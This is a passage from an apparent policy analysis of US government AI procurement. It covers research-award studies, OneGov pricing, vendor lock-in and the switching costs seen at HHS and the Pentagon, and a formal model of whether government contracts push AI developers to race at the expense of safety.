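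Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared the two kinds of contest. In both, three officials scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many of the top scorers won. Like the Italian study of public works, the paper used cases on either side of a cutoff, comparing companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. The main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before. The researchers tracked them until early 2023.

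| Effect of winning on a company's chance of | Open contest | Conventional contest |
|---|---|---|
| A later military contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Later venture capital investment | Up about 12 points | No effect |
| A later patent | Up 8.9 points | Slightly negative |
| More awards from the same programme | No effect | Up sharply, but the evidence is weak |

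The first row is the most relevant to entrenchment. About 17% of the companies in the sample later got a military contract, so an increase of 11.4 points is large, though the margin of error is wide. The last row suggests that a Conventional win mostly led to more wins of the same kind. Critics of the programme call companies that depend on such awards "SBIR mills". In 2019 only about a quarter of the Pentagon's SBIR winners had gone three years without an award, compared with about half at the Department of Energy.

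The way the Air Force framed its requests seems to matter in its own right, even though Open contests attracted different companies. Open applicants were more likely than Conventional ones to have venture capital already (9.7% against 2.3%). But among 507 companies that had entered Conventional contests before trying an Open one, winning the Open contest still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the Conventional programme, winners of the vaguer contests also later produced more patents than winners of the very specific ones.

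The Open awards were also smaller and shorter, paying about $50,000 for three months of work, while Conventional awards paid $150,000 for nine. Some of the benefit may come from this shorter cycle. Every winner had beaten other applicants in a scored contest, so the results are good evidence for loosening the specification but very little evidence for dropping the contest.

The study also covers companies very different from frontier AI developers. Half the applicants had five employees or fewer, and a $50,000 award would make no difference to Google. The first row counts any later contract as a success, whatever its size. One of the researchers, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force.

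Still, some winners of these awards went on to get much larger contracts. Anduril, which makes military drones and software, got its first US government contract through an Open contest in 2019. By the end of 2023, its contracts with several parts of the military were worth at least $756 million. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and one other company over Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build a new type of drone aircraft.

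### What AI companies think of the Pentagon as a customer

A common argument for fast-track purchasing is that ordinary procurement drives AI companies away. Bowne (2023) tested this in a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, by surveying American firms whose AI products might have a military use. Of the 370 firms invited, 111 completed the survey, and 15 of their managers gave longer interviews.

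About three-quarters had a positive or very positive view of the Pentagon as a customer, and only one firm had a very negative view. They were much less happy with the buying process:

- 88% agreed to some degree that competing for a Pentagon contract was slower and harder than competing for a commercial one.
- 79% thought that carrying out the contract cost more.
- Fewer than 4% thought it was easy to get into the defence market.

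Of these companies, 96% called it extremely or very important to discuss the problem with the buyer before signing, and 86% said the same of a fast award and prompt funding. A rushed purchase that leaves no time for that discussion could therefore put off some of the companies it is meant to attract.

Bowne concludes that the Pentagon should make more use of other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts it later used for its frontier AI prototypes. Bowne's survey supports this only indirectly. Asked whether they would choose a standard contract over one of these agreements, 39% of respondents leaned against the standard contract, 14% leaned towards it and 47% had no view. Bowne left the question out of the analysis because many respondents had too little experience of either type of contract to give a useful answer.

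A bigger problem with the sample is that firms chose whether to take part, and 77% of those that did had already worked for the Pentagon. Companies unwilling to work with the military had little reason to answer 73 questions about it, especially from a researcher who told them he worked for the Pentagon. Bowne warns against generalising from the results. The thesis also predates the Pentagon's agreements with frontier providers, and about 84% of the firms were small businesses. The survey shows that paperwork annoys companies willing to sell to the Pentagon, but it is much less informative about unwilling ones.

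### How often a prototype leads to production

Other transaction agreements are supposed to solve the problem that Bowne's respondents described. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) explains that, since a defence act for fiscal year 2015, they have also allowed a project to move from prototype to production without a second competition. The Pentagon's records are too poor to show how often it uses this route.

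In fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon obligated over $16 billion through other transaction agreements for prototypes and $2 billion through other transaction agreements for production. Some prototypes go into production under standard contracts instead, and GAO found major errors in the Pentagon's list of those contracts. Only seven of the 48 entries for fiscal year 2023 were standard production contracts, and most of the others were other transaction agreements.

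GAO's closer look at 18 weapons programmes suggests that the shortcut is uncommon for major weapons. Only two planned to use it. One was software for controlling missile-warning satellites, where officials valued the time it would save. Ten others planned to return to standard contracts, two expected to deliver everything through prototypes, and four had not decided. Army officials on some programmes had wanted production agreements, but their leaders thought the programmes were too expensive for that. The 18 are not a representative sample. Standard contracts can also be awarded without competition, so there may be more than two uncompeted production deals.

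Officials told GAO that existing commercial products and small software projects suit production agreements better than complex new weapons do. By that reasoning, these agreements are much more likely to be used for chatbots than for missiles.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon created in 2015 to buy commercial technology, has a higher rate. It made 450 prototype awards from fiscal years 2016 to 2023 and reported that 51% of completed prototypes went into production, according to a separate GAO audit. That figure leaves out unfinished prototypes and covers several kinds of deal. The unit's *FY 2022 DIU Transitions Impact Memo* gives a listing in GSA's catalogue as one example of a transition, but a listing only lets a company sell and doesn't guarantee any sales.

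The unit's contests seem to be open. *Defense Innovation Unit Transitioned 10 Commercial Prototypes to DOD Users* (Edwards, 2024) reports that it received 1,768 proposals for 33 solicitations in fiscal year 2023, or about 54 each. The unit took an average of 197 days to make an award, longer than the 179-day median for ordinary new contracts that later orders could draw on. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but flexible rules evidently don't guarantee fast awards.

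### Who gets the money

Ten recipients accounted for 57% of the $62.9 billion that the Pentagon obligated through other transaction agreements from 2021 to 2024, but the money is less concentrated than that suggests because four of the ten manage consortia, groups of companies and universities that share out projects among their members. GAO notes that the largest of the four, Advanced Technology International, passed on most of its $15.5 billion. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon received $8.2 billion directly, or 13% of the total, and may have received more through consortia.

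The other two were Microsoft and the drug maker AstraZeneca, and the Pentagon counts both as "nontraditional" contractors. Legally, a company qualifies if it has not, in the past year, performed a defence contract that is fully subject to the government's cost accounting standards. A giant company that sells ordinary commercial products can easily meet this test, which is how a Google agreement can satisfy a rule meant to attract outsiders.

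About 94% of the money went to agreements in which at least one nontraditional company played a significant part, but the Pentagon doesn't know how much of that money those companies received. In four consortia that GAO examined, nontraditional companies led roughly 50% to 60% of the projects, which means many of them win work in their own name. On the 18 weapons programmes, however, they were usually subcontractors to an established defence company.

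### How a newcomer becomes an incumbent

Newcomers often need the prospect of a large follow-on contract before they will invest. The Defense Innovation Unit's memo called production contracts investors' "true measure" of whether the Pentagon is serious about new suppliers. Belenzon and Cioaca, cited by Howell and colleagues, found that government research contracts increase companies' own research spending because they may lead to later sales without competition. But sales made without competition can also shut out later newcomers.

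The second step can be opened to competition, as it was with SpaceX. In 2006, before SpaceX had reached orbit, NASA agreed to pay it fixed sums for meeting milestones towards a cargo service for the International Space Station. NASA dropped another company from the programme for missing its milestones, then held a new competition for the delivery contracts and chose SpaceX and Orbital Sciences in 2008.

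Military launches were harder for newcomers to win, because United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had a near-monopoly on them. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 over a large order that it had no chance to bid for, and settled the next year. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 of the 54 launches in a batch of the most demanding missions. United Launch Alliance got 19, and Blue Origin, a newer entrant, got 7.

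NASA became more dependent on SpaceX than the Space Force did, even though it had paid two companies to carry astronauts. Boeing's capsule had trouble on its first crewed flight in 2024, and its two astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule. Because its own capsule worked, SpaceX was left as the only American company able to take crews to the International Space Station. In June 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Elon Musk said that SpaceX would begin retiring the capsule, which would have left NASA with no American replacement. He withdrew the threat within hours.

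A lawsuit helped the data-analysis company Palantir sell its software to the Army. In 2016 Palantir sued because the Army planned to pay a contractor to develop a new intelligence system without properly considering products already on sale. A 1994 law requires agencies to prefer commercial products where they can. The court ruled for Palantir that October, and in 2019 the Army chose its software over Raytheon's after testing both.

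In August 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir that combined 75 contracts into one, with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. The Army expected better prices from buying in bulk. But officials would have had a reason to look at alternatives as each of the 75 contracts expired, and a single ten-year agreement removes most of those occasions. The preference for commercial products may now help Palantir too, since its software is the commercial product that Army staff already know.

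Control of technical information can have a similar effect. Clifford Chance's summary of the Pentagon report describes the risk when only the original manufacturer can supply an upgrade. Defense Daily reported in 2025 that GAO had examined programmes including the F-35 fighter and found no comprehensive Pentagon strategy for sole-source contracts and rights to technical data. The AI equivalent would be an agency that can't move its instructions, test results or agent records to another provider.

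Some newcomers are bought by incumbents instead of becoming established contractors themselves. On one Army programme that GAO studied, a nontraditional subcontractor had trouble meeting government accounting rules when the work moved to a standard contract. The prime contractor solved the problem by buying the company.

A large early award doesn't guarantee a lasting position either. By April 2025 the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion for Microsoft's augmented-reality headset, most of what Microsoft received through other transaction agreements in those years. But the Army still planned a new competition for the next version. The headset had technical trouble, so soldiers probably never came to rely on it the way analysts rely on Palantir's software.

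## Are the AI providers that came first now hard to displace?

The first OneGov prices for frontier AI began to expire in autumn 2026, so there is now some evidence of what happens after a nearly free year. OpenAI and Anthropic had each charged $1 per agency. Google undercut them with Gemini at $0.47, and xAI offered Grok at $0.42 for 18 months. These differences were too small to affect an agency's choice, so the companies were probably competing for users and publicity more than on price.

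According to FedScoop, a GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. The federal government has far fewer civilian employees than that, so the figure probably includes military staff or counts some people more than once. It also includes everyone with access to the tools, whether or not they use them.

OpenAI's new deal runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028 and takes 50% off tokens. Anthropic's takes 40% off until January 2029. Google has kept its introductory price. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that the $0.47 offer expired on November 15 and was extended for the second time two days later, until February 28, 2027. According to the reseller's page for Gemini, agencies must move to a per-user price when the promotion ends, but the page did not list that price.

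### What an agency pays now

Bell, a procurement lawyer, writes in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* that the usual commercial price for a business chatbot is $20 to $35 per user per month. At that price, an agency with 10,000 staff would pay $2.4 million to $4.2 million a year. Such an agency paid a dollar or less in the first year of OneGov.

The new bill depends on how much text people send and receive. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI has waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. This saves an agency with 10,000 staff $1.8 million a year before usage charges. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum purchase. The table shows the same agency's yearly token bill at three assumed levels of use.

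| Tokens per person per month, at list price (assumed) | Full price | OpenAI, 50% off | Anthropic, 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $240,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 |
| $20 | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | $1.44 million |
| $100 | $12 million | $6 million | $7.2 million |

Gemini costs such an agency 47 cents until the end of February. The table doesn't show that OpenAI is cheaper than Anthropic, because the companies' token prices differ and their models may use different amounts of text for the same task.

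A typical agency is probably near the first row today, since average use of the Pentagon's chatbot portal was light and occasional prompts cost little. But a low average can include a few people whose use is very expensive. If 500 of the 10,000 used $400 of tokens a month, perhaps for coding, and the rest used $2, the 500 would account for more than 90% of the bill. An analyst at Forrester, a research firm, made the same point about private companies in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

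So most agencies have gone from paying almost nothing to paying less than the commercial price. That increase is far smaller than the one feared by Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department. In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, he accused the companies of getting agencies to build their workflows around a $1 product that might later cost "a million dollars a minute".

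The discounts are weaker protection than they look, though. GSA described OpenAI's offer as "stable, discounted pricing", but only the discount percentage is stable, and OpenAI can still change the list price or release a more expensive model. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that compared GSA's announcement with its OneGov page, reports that the terms include "most-favored" pricing protections. Such a clause usually promises that no comparable customer gets a better price. If this one works that way, competition for private customers would help hold down the government's price too. OpenAI must also give GSA data on use, and both will review progress after a year.

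It is also hard to tell how good a 50% discount is. Large customers seldom pay list price, and OpenAI's head of government sales told FedScoop that big departments would probably get better terms than commercial customers because of their size. In the worked price model, the supplier exploits a dependent customer by charging more than its costs at renewal, but nobody outside these companies knows their costs. The lack of a minimum purchase is better evidence against lock-in than the discount, because an agency can cut its spending to zero without breaking a contract.

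Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that the new discount will save governments $1 billion. A 40% discount saves that much on purchases that would cost $2.5 billion at full price, so Anthropic expects governments to pay it about $1.5 billion. If the estimate covers the whole agreement, that is roughly $670 million a year, including sales to states and cities. The forecast is Anthropic's own, and the company has an incentive to estimate high because a larger savings figure makes the discount sound more generous.

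### Did the government lose its bargaining power?

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who warned of "behavioral lock-in", argued more fully in a March 2026 paper on the promotional prices that a nominal price makes a deal look exciting and safe, while the real costs "arrive later". By renewal, an agency would have to pay for a new licence and undo months of habits and workflows. She predicted that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal" and urged them to secure terms, and the ability to leave, while the tools were still nearly free.

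In response, Laura Stanton, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, said in August that OneGov had saved $1.6 billion. In September GSA put the total at about $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI agreements that gave access to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The AI savings work out to $400 per person, or about $33 a month for a year, which is close to the top of the commercial price range. That looks like what GSA would get by assuming that nearly everyone with access would otherwise have had a full-price licence. Agencies would surely have bought far fewer licences, so the real savings are probably much smaller, although GSA did get a great deal of software for almost nothing.

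The savings also don't resolve Tillipman's worry about the price after the promotion. Stanton had a better reply, that agencies lose bargaining power when each negotiates alone. They could both be right. GSA probably gets better terms than a single department would, but worse terms than it could have got before people came to rely on the tools. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, argued that agencies would have to pay to connect and maintain the software even if they had bought it at full price. She is right about the cost of adopting a product, but her argument doesn't address the cost of leaving one.

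The autumn renewals count somewhat against Tillipman's prediction. With several suppliers on similar terms, GSA could threaten to steer agencies elsewhere, and it got discounts without commitments. But the timing supports her prediction. GSA announced OpenAI's terms 20 days before the old deal ended, and Anthropic's four days before, so an agency that disliked the new price had little time to retrain its staff on another product. Taking a tool away may also lead staff to use unapproved ones, since 27% of government professionals in a Thomson Reuters study said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

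### The protest that GAO wouldn't decide

Ask Sage, a small company whose platform powers an Army AI workspace, challenged the $1 deals almost as soon as GSA announced them. It argued that a $1 unlimited licence was inconsistent with commercial practice, would lock agencies in and would hinder later competition. It also raised security objections, including that Claude did not meet export-control rules for defence information.

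GAO dismissed the case on December 18, 2025 without considering any of this. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA added Claude to an existing contract with Carahsoft, a reseller, in July 2025, and then changed Claude's listed price to $1. GAO generally reviews a change to an awarded contract only if the change goes beyond the contract's original scope, and only a company that could have bid for the contract can protest on that ground. Ask Sage didn't qualify because it sells its own products through the same Carahsoft contract, which made it a supplier and not a bidder. GAO dismissed the matching protest over ChatGPT on the same day.

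Ask Sage had a commercial interest in winning, because it is hard to sell access to AI models when agencies can get them for $1. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, told Washington Technology (*GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*, 2025) that the deals used "exploitative loopholes" and would lock agencies in. GAO's decision is not evidence against that claim, but it does establish that the companies most likely to lose sales may be unable to protest. Carahsoft's contract carries products from more than 300 companies, and selling through Carahsoft does not by itself entitle any of them to protest a rival's new price. Other resellers might be able to protest, but they have less reason to care what a model costs.

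### A no-bid award at the health department

The clearest sign of lock-in so far comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the first agency to take the $1 ChatGPT offer. A couple of months after giving its staff ChatGPT, HHS gave them Claude as well. Having two leading chatbots should make either one easier to drop.

On October 19, 2026, twelve days before Anthropic's $1 offer was due to end, HHS announced that it planned to award Anthropic a contract without competition (FedScoop, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026). HHS wrote in the notice that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. ChatGPT and Gemini do all of these in some form, but HHS had defined the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment",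 which only the incumbent can meet.

Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She thought HHS simply wanted to avoid the trouble of switching, which "is not a normal justification" for skipping competition.

Price can't explain why HHS chose Claude, because Gemini was available to any agency for 47 cents at the time. Either HHS thought Claude was a better product, or it thought moving people to another one would cost too much. Only the second would be entrenchment, and the notice fits that explanation better, since officials who thought Claude was better could have said so. But the award was meant to be temporary. HHS plans a competition for frontier models that would give several companies a place on one agreement, and its result will be better evidence of whether early providers are hard to displace.

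ChatGPT reached HHS staff first, but Anthropic became the supplier that HHS said it could not do without. Earlier in 2026 the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini after the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Because Elsa is the agency's own chatbot running on a commercial model, staff could keep the tool they knew while the model changed. Replacing Claude where staff used it directly would have meant moving them to a different product.

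### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon has faced a much harsher test of switching AI providers. On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military use, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using its technology. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. Anthropic's Claude was more deeply embedded there than any other model. The German technology news site heise reported in *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* that Claude had been the only AI service the Pentagon allowed for confidential work.

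Estimates of replacement time varied with what people counted as replacement. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* said that swapping models on a classified network would take minutes, but retraining the people who relied on the old one would take much longer. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), a contractor expected that recertifying systems could take months. Capacity, a telecoms trade publication, reported that full replacement could take 18 months because Claude was built into many systems.

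Moving the Pentagon's classified AI work off Claude seems to take at least seven months. Claude was still on classified systems when the six months were up, and DefenseScoop reported in September that the Pentagon was poised to move all of that work off Claude by October. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it finished on time or said what the change cost.

The model was easier to replace than the software built around it. Developers lost custom agents they had built to process large volumes of data, according to Fine Day Radio, which summarised Reuters' reporting. Palantir had to put other models into Maven and rebuild parts of the software. Much of the use of Claude continued in the meantime. Some staff deliberately delayed the change and kept building workflows with Claude, and others prepared to return to it because they expected the dispute to end. Capacity's sources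 said the military was still using it despite the blacklisting.

This overstates how hard it is to switch. Staff who expected Claude to come back had a reason to wait, which they wouldn't have had if the Pentagon had simply chosen another supplier. Many also thought Claude was better, and resistance to a worse product isn't entrenchment. One IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a senior administration official said that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government uses.

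However, the Pentagon acted under a presidential order and was willing to put up with the disruption. A rival offering the same quality for 10% less would probably not have persuaded officials to spend seven months rebuilding and reapproving systems. So Claude was hard to displace through ordinary competition, but a determined buyer could still remove it in well under a year, much faster than the 18 months some people expected.

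### Where most of the money goes

Most federal AI money goes to companies that don't make the models. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, published by the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted $7.2 billion in obligations and a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9% of the potential value. HHS, the next biggest buyer by number of contracts, had AI contracts with a potential value of $138 million.

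The researchers took contract records collected by the company Leadership Connect and kept every new contract with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description. This gave them 1,743 contracts dating from September 2023 to March 2026, so their figures are totals for about 30 months, not spending in 2026. Their previous batch covered about 20 months and had $675 million in obligations. Total obligations were almost eleven times as large in the new batch, but average monthly obligations were only about seven times as large.

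*Federal AI Spending in 2026*, an article by Dawson, Denford and Desouza published by IBM, lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the leaders by contract value. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. The others are mostly integrators, companies that build and run systems for agencies, often using another company's model. The Pentagon obligated about $8 million in total when it signed its 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, about 0.1% of the $7.2 billion.

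A search for a word in a contract's description is a crude way to find AI spending, and it can err in either direction:

- It misses a contract that pays for AI but doesn't mention it, such as a general cloud order through which an office uses Claude or Gemini.
- It counts the whole value of a large IT contract that mentions AI, even if AI is a small part of the work.
- It credits the money to the company that signed the contract. If Palantir pays a model maker for use of its model, the payment counts as Palantir's.
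- The potential value consists of ceilings. The government had committed only about 8% of it, and a ceiling that several companies share may appear in more than one record.

The data are therefore poor evidence of how much OpenAI or Anthropic earns from the government, but better evidence of who holds the contracts. Palantir's Maven contracts are potentially worth over $1 billion. When the Pentagon banned Claude, the model inside Maven, Palantir had extra work to do but kept the programme. An agency that wanted to drop Palantir would have to replace the data connections, the screens that analysts use and the approvals for the whole system. In defence, the integrators that hold the contracts are therefore probably harder to displace than the model makers that supply them.

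That could change if model makers start doing integration work themselves, as Microsoft's consultants did with its free upgrades. GSA (2025) listed technical support for agencies among the terms of Anthropic's $1 offer. Anthropic's new agreement adds a programme to help agencies deploy Claude, like those it already runs for private customers.

### Agencies, the federal market and the frontier market

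How easily a single agency can change providers depends on what it has built. If staff mostly ask a chatbot questions, the provider should be easy to displace, though the change will bring some retraining and a lot of complaints. The Transportation Department, for example, chose Google's office software and transferred its first users in about 22 days, with some 50,000 more due to follow during 2026. Its five-year, $89 million contract will make the next move harder. An agency with AI agents that read its records and act on them is in the Pentagon's position, and should expect a change to take months.

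No single provider looks entrenched across the federal market. Anthropic reports that use of Claude in civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, even though the president ordered those agencies to stop using it during that time. OpenAI got the first OneGov deal for a chatbot and Google at first had the Pentagon's portal to itself, but neither has kept competitors out. It would help to know how prompts on the portal have divided between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok since August, because Google's head start there was the longest.

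The early providers may be better protected as a group. The four that got prototype agreements in 2025 are also the four makers of frontier models on GSA's front page. Stanton has invited more AI companies to come forward, and newcomers still get in. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reports on a Maryland company that sells a computing platform and is separate from GSA's USAi. But that company doesn't compete with GPT-6 or Claude, and neither does Perplexity, which runs on other companies' models. Few other American companies make models at that level, so it is hard to tell whether the government's buying has kept anyone out. Reflection could be the first test, if it releases a model as good as the others and agencies then buy it.

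Government sales are too small to decide who leads the frontier market as a whole. Axios compared the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon agreement with the company's annual revenue of $14 billion in February 2026. The ceiling was about 1.4% of that revenue, and the money obligated at signing was about 0.01%. Even the $670 million a year implied by Anthropic's own forecast would be less than 5%. Anthropic remained one of the leading developers after losing its largest potential government customer, so a rival that never wins a federal contract could probably be a leading developer too.

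## Does government demand make developers race?

Government sales are too small to decide which company leads the frontier market, but they could affect how carefully the leading companies work. A government contract makes winning more valuable, which could encourage developers to race at the expense of safety. The strength of this effect depends on the size of the contract and on what a developer expects to lose if it neglects safety.

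### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit µ (mu), and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

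A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, it values the rival's success as much as its own, and at 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety a little becomes a little more likely to win, which is worth more to it if enmity is high. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases are rarer when there are more teams, so cutting safety adds less risk. The two effects balance when safety equals µ divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

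Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

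In the model, more enmity between teams always raises the risk. More teams usually raise it too, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take fewer precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Risk also falls as capability matters more (a higher µ), because skill then decides the race and teams gain little by taking fewer precautions.

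Knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team can then see when cutting corners would be to its advantage. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

A contract that only the winner can get widens the gap between winning and losing, so it has the same effect as more enmity between teams. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, a contract that makes success worth a quarter more raises it to 0.6. The risk of disaster then rises from 0 to 17% if neither team knows either capability, from 56% to 58% if each team knows only its own, and from 42% to 48% if both teams know both capabilities.

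The model is most useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect. Its figures aren't forecasts, because it covers a single race with one winner and no second prize, while governments buy AI repeatedly and often from several companies.

### Two firms and a public contract

In an illustrative example, two firms compete for private business worth 200. Each has 100 units of money, staff and computing power to divide between capability and safety. Each values a unit of safety at 1, perhaps because safety prevents accidents that would hurt the firm. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the two firms' total capability effort.

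Each firm spends 50 on capability and 50 on safety. If one firm moved another unit from safety to capability, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 51/101, or about 50.5%. With a prize of 200, that increase is worth about 1, the same as the lost unit of safety. In general, each firm spends a quarter of the prize on capability.

Adding a public contract worth 40 raises the prize to 240. Each firm then spends 60 on capability, and safety falls to 40. If the firms compete for only half of the contract and the government splits the rest equally whatever they do, the contested prize is 220 and safety is 45.

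Splitting orders according to merit doesn't reduce racing, because a firm that expects 51% of the orders has the same incentive to race as a firm with a 51% chance of getting them all. A multiple-award contract reduces racing only if each supplier gets some of the work regardless of how its model ranks.

The government can also change what it rewards. If every buyer, public and private, counts a unit of safety effort as one fifth of a unit of capability effort, safety rises to 65, well above its level before the government bought anything. If only the government does this, safety is about 43.

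| Buyers and what they count | Capability effort per firm | Safety effort per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Private prize of 200, capability only | 50 | 50 |
| Public contract of 40 added, capability only | 60 | 40 |
| Same contract, half of it contested | 55 | 45 |
| Same contract fully contested, government alone counts safety at one fifth | 57 | 43 |
| Same contract fully contested, all buyers count safety at one fifth | 35 | 65 |

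The last two rows assume that the buyer can see safety effort. A buyer can compare chatbots in an afternoon, but it can't easily tell whether a developer spent three months or three days looking for dangerous behaviour. If firms can get the same credit from a well-written report alone, they have no reason to do the extra work, and safety drops back to 40.

The contest also assumes that budgets are fixed, that capability and safety compete for the same resources, and that a unit of safety is always worth 1. If public revenue instead gave each firm 10 more units to spend, all 10 would go to safety in this model, because capability spending depends only on the prize. Real firms would probably split the money between capability and safety, but this result is a reason to doubt that government contracts always reduce safety.

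Capability is harmless in this contest, which is unrealistic. In later models of the trade-off between safety and performance, a more capable system is usually more dangerous unless safety keeps up. Suppose, for example, that a firm's chance of avoiding an accident is its safety effort divided by its total effort, and that a firm gets none of the prize if it has an accident. Two firms with 100 units of effort each would then put about 33 into capability, and each would have a 67% chance of avoiding an accident.

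If a new technique made safety effort twice as effective, each firm would raise its capability spending to about 44, because capability would be less risky to pursue. The chance of a safe outcome would then be only 72%, compared with 80% if the firms kept the same budgets.

In this version, the size of the prize doesn't matter, because a bigger prize also gives the firm more to lose in an accident. Government demand therefore encourages racing only to the extent that developers can avoid the cost of their accidents. They can probably avoid much of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported a warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

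### How large is the public prize?

The contract in the contest is worth a fifth of the private business. Anthropic's actual ratio is far lower, since government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026), which relied on Reuters' reading of the company's then-unpublished share prospectus.

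Anthropic told investors that it had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). At that pace its annual revenue would be about $67 billion, 1% of which is about $670 million. Anthropic's forecast for its new government-wide discount implies roughly the same amount. If the public contract in the contest were 1% of the private prize, each firm's safety effort would fall from 50 to 49.5.

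The share might have been higher if the president had not ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports court statements by the company's head of public-sector sales. He said the annual value of Anthropic's public-sector business had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. This growth was from a small base. He also expected the company to lose more than $150 million a year from current and expected Pentagon contracts, which is about 1% of the $14 billion a year it was earning at the time.

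OpenAI, Google and xAI do not appear to have published comparable shares. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also sells launches to NASA and the Space Force, so the government's goodwill is probably worth much more to SpaceX than its sales of Grok.

A developer can gain or lose more than its direct government sales, because companies that build on its model may also sell to the government. Figma, which makes design software, told investors that it might lose government sales because it had built AI features on Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Anthropic's executives told the court that the company could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon.

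Political favour could be worth more to a developer than any contract. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled them for all its customers to ensure compliance. The government later lifted the restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company's prospectus lists both the restrictions and the purchasing ban as risks. Nothing in the story suggests that Commerce was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, but a developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to be on good terms with the government.

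Classified work also gives a company experience it can't get elsewhere. Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, where it has worked since June 2024. Officials who have seen a model handle classified material are probably more willing to trust it with the next task.

There is also evidence that a developer can survive losing the government's favour, and might even benefit. Quartz reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in the months after the dispute began. Its paid consumer subscriptions also more than doubled, though most of this growth in revenue and subscriptions surely had other causes.

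If prestige, favour and access together made the public prize ten times as large as direct sales, the public prize in the contest would be 20, and safety would fall from 50 to 45. That drop would matter, but private customers would still account for most of the pressure.

### What officials have asked for

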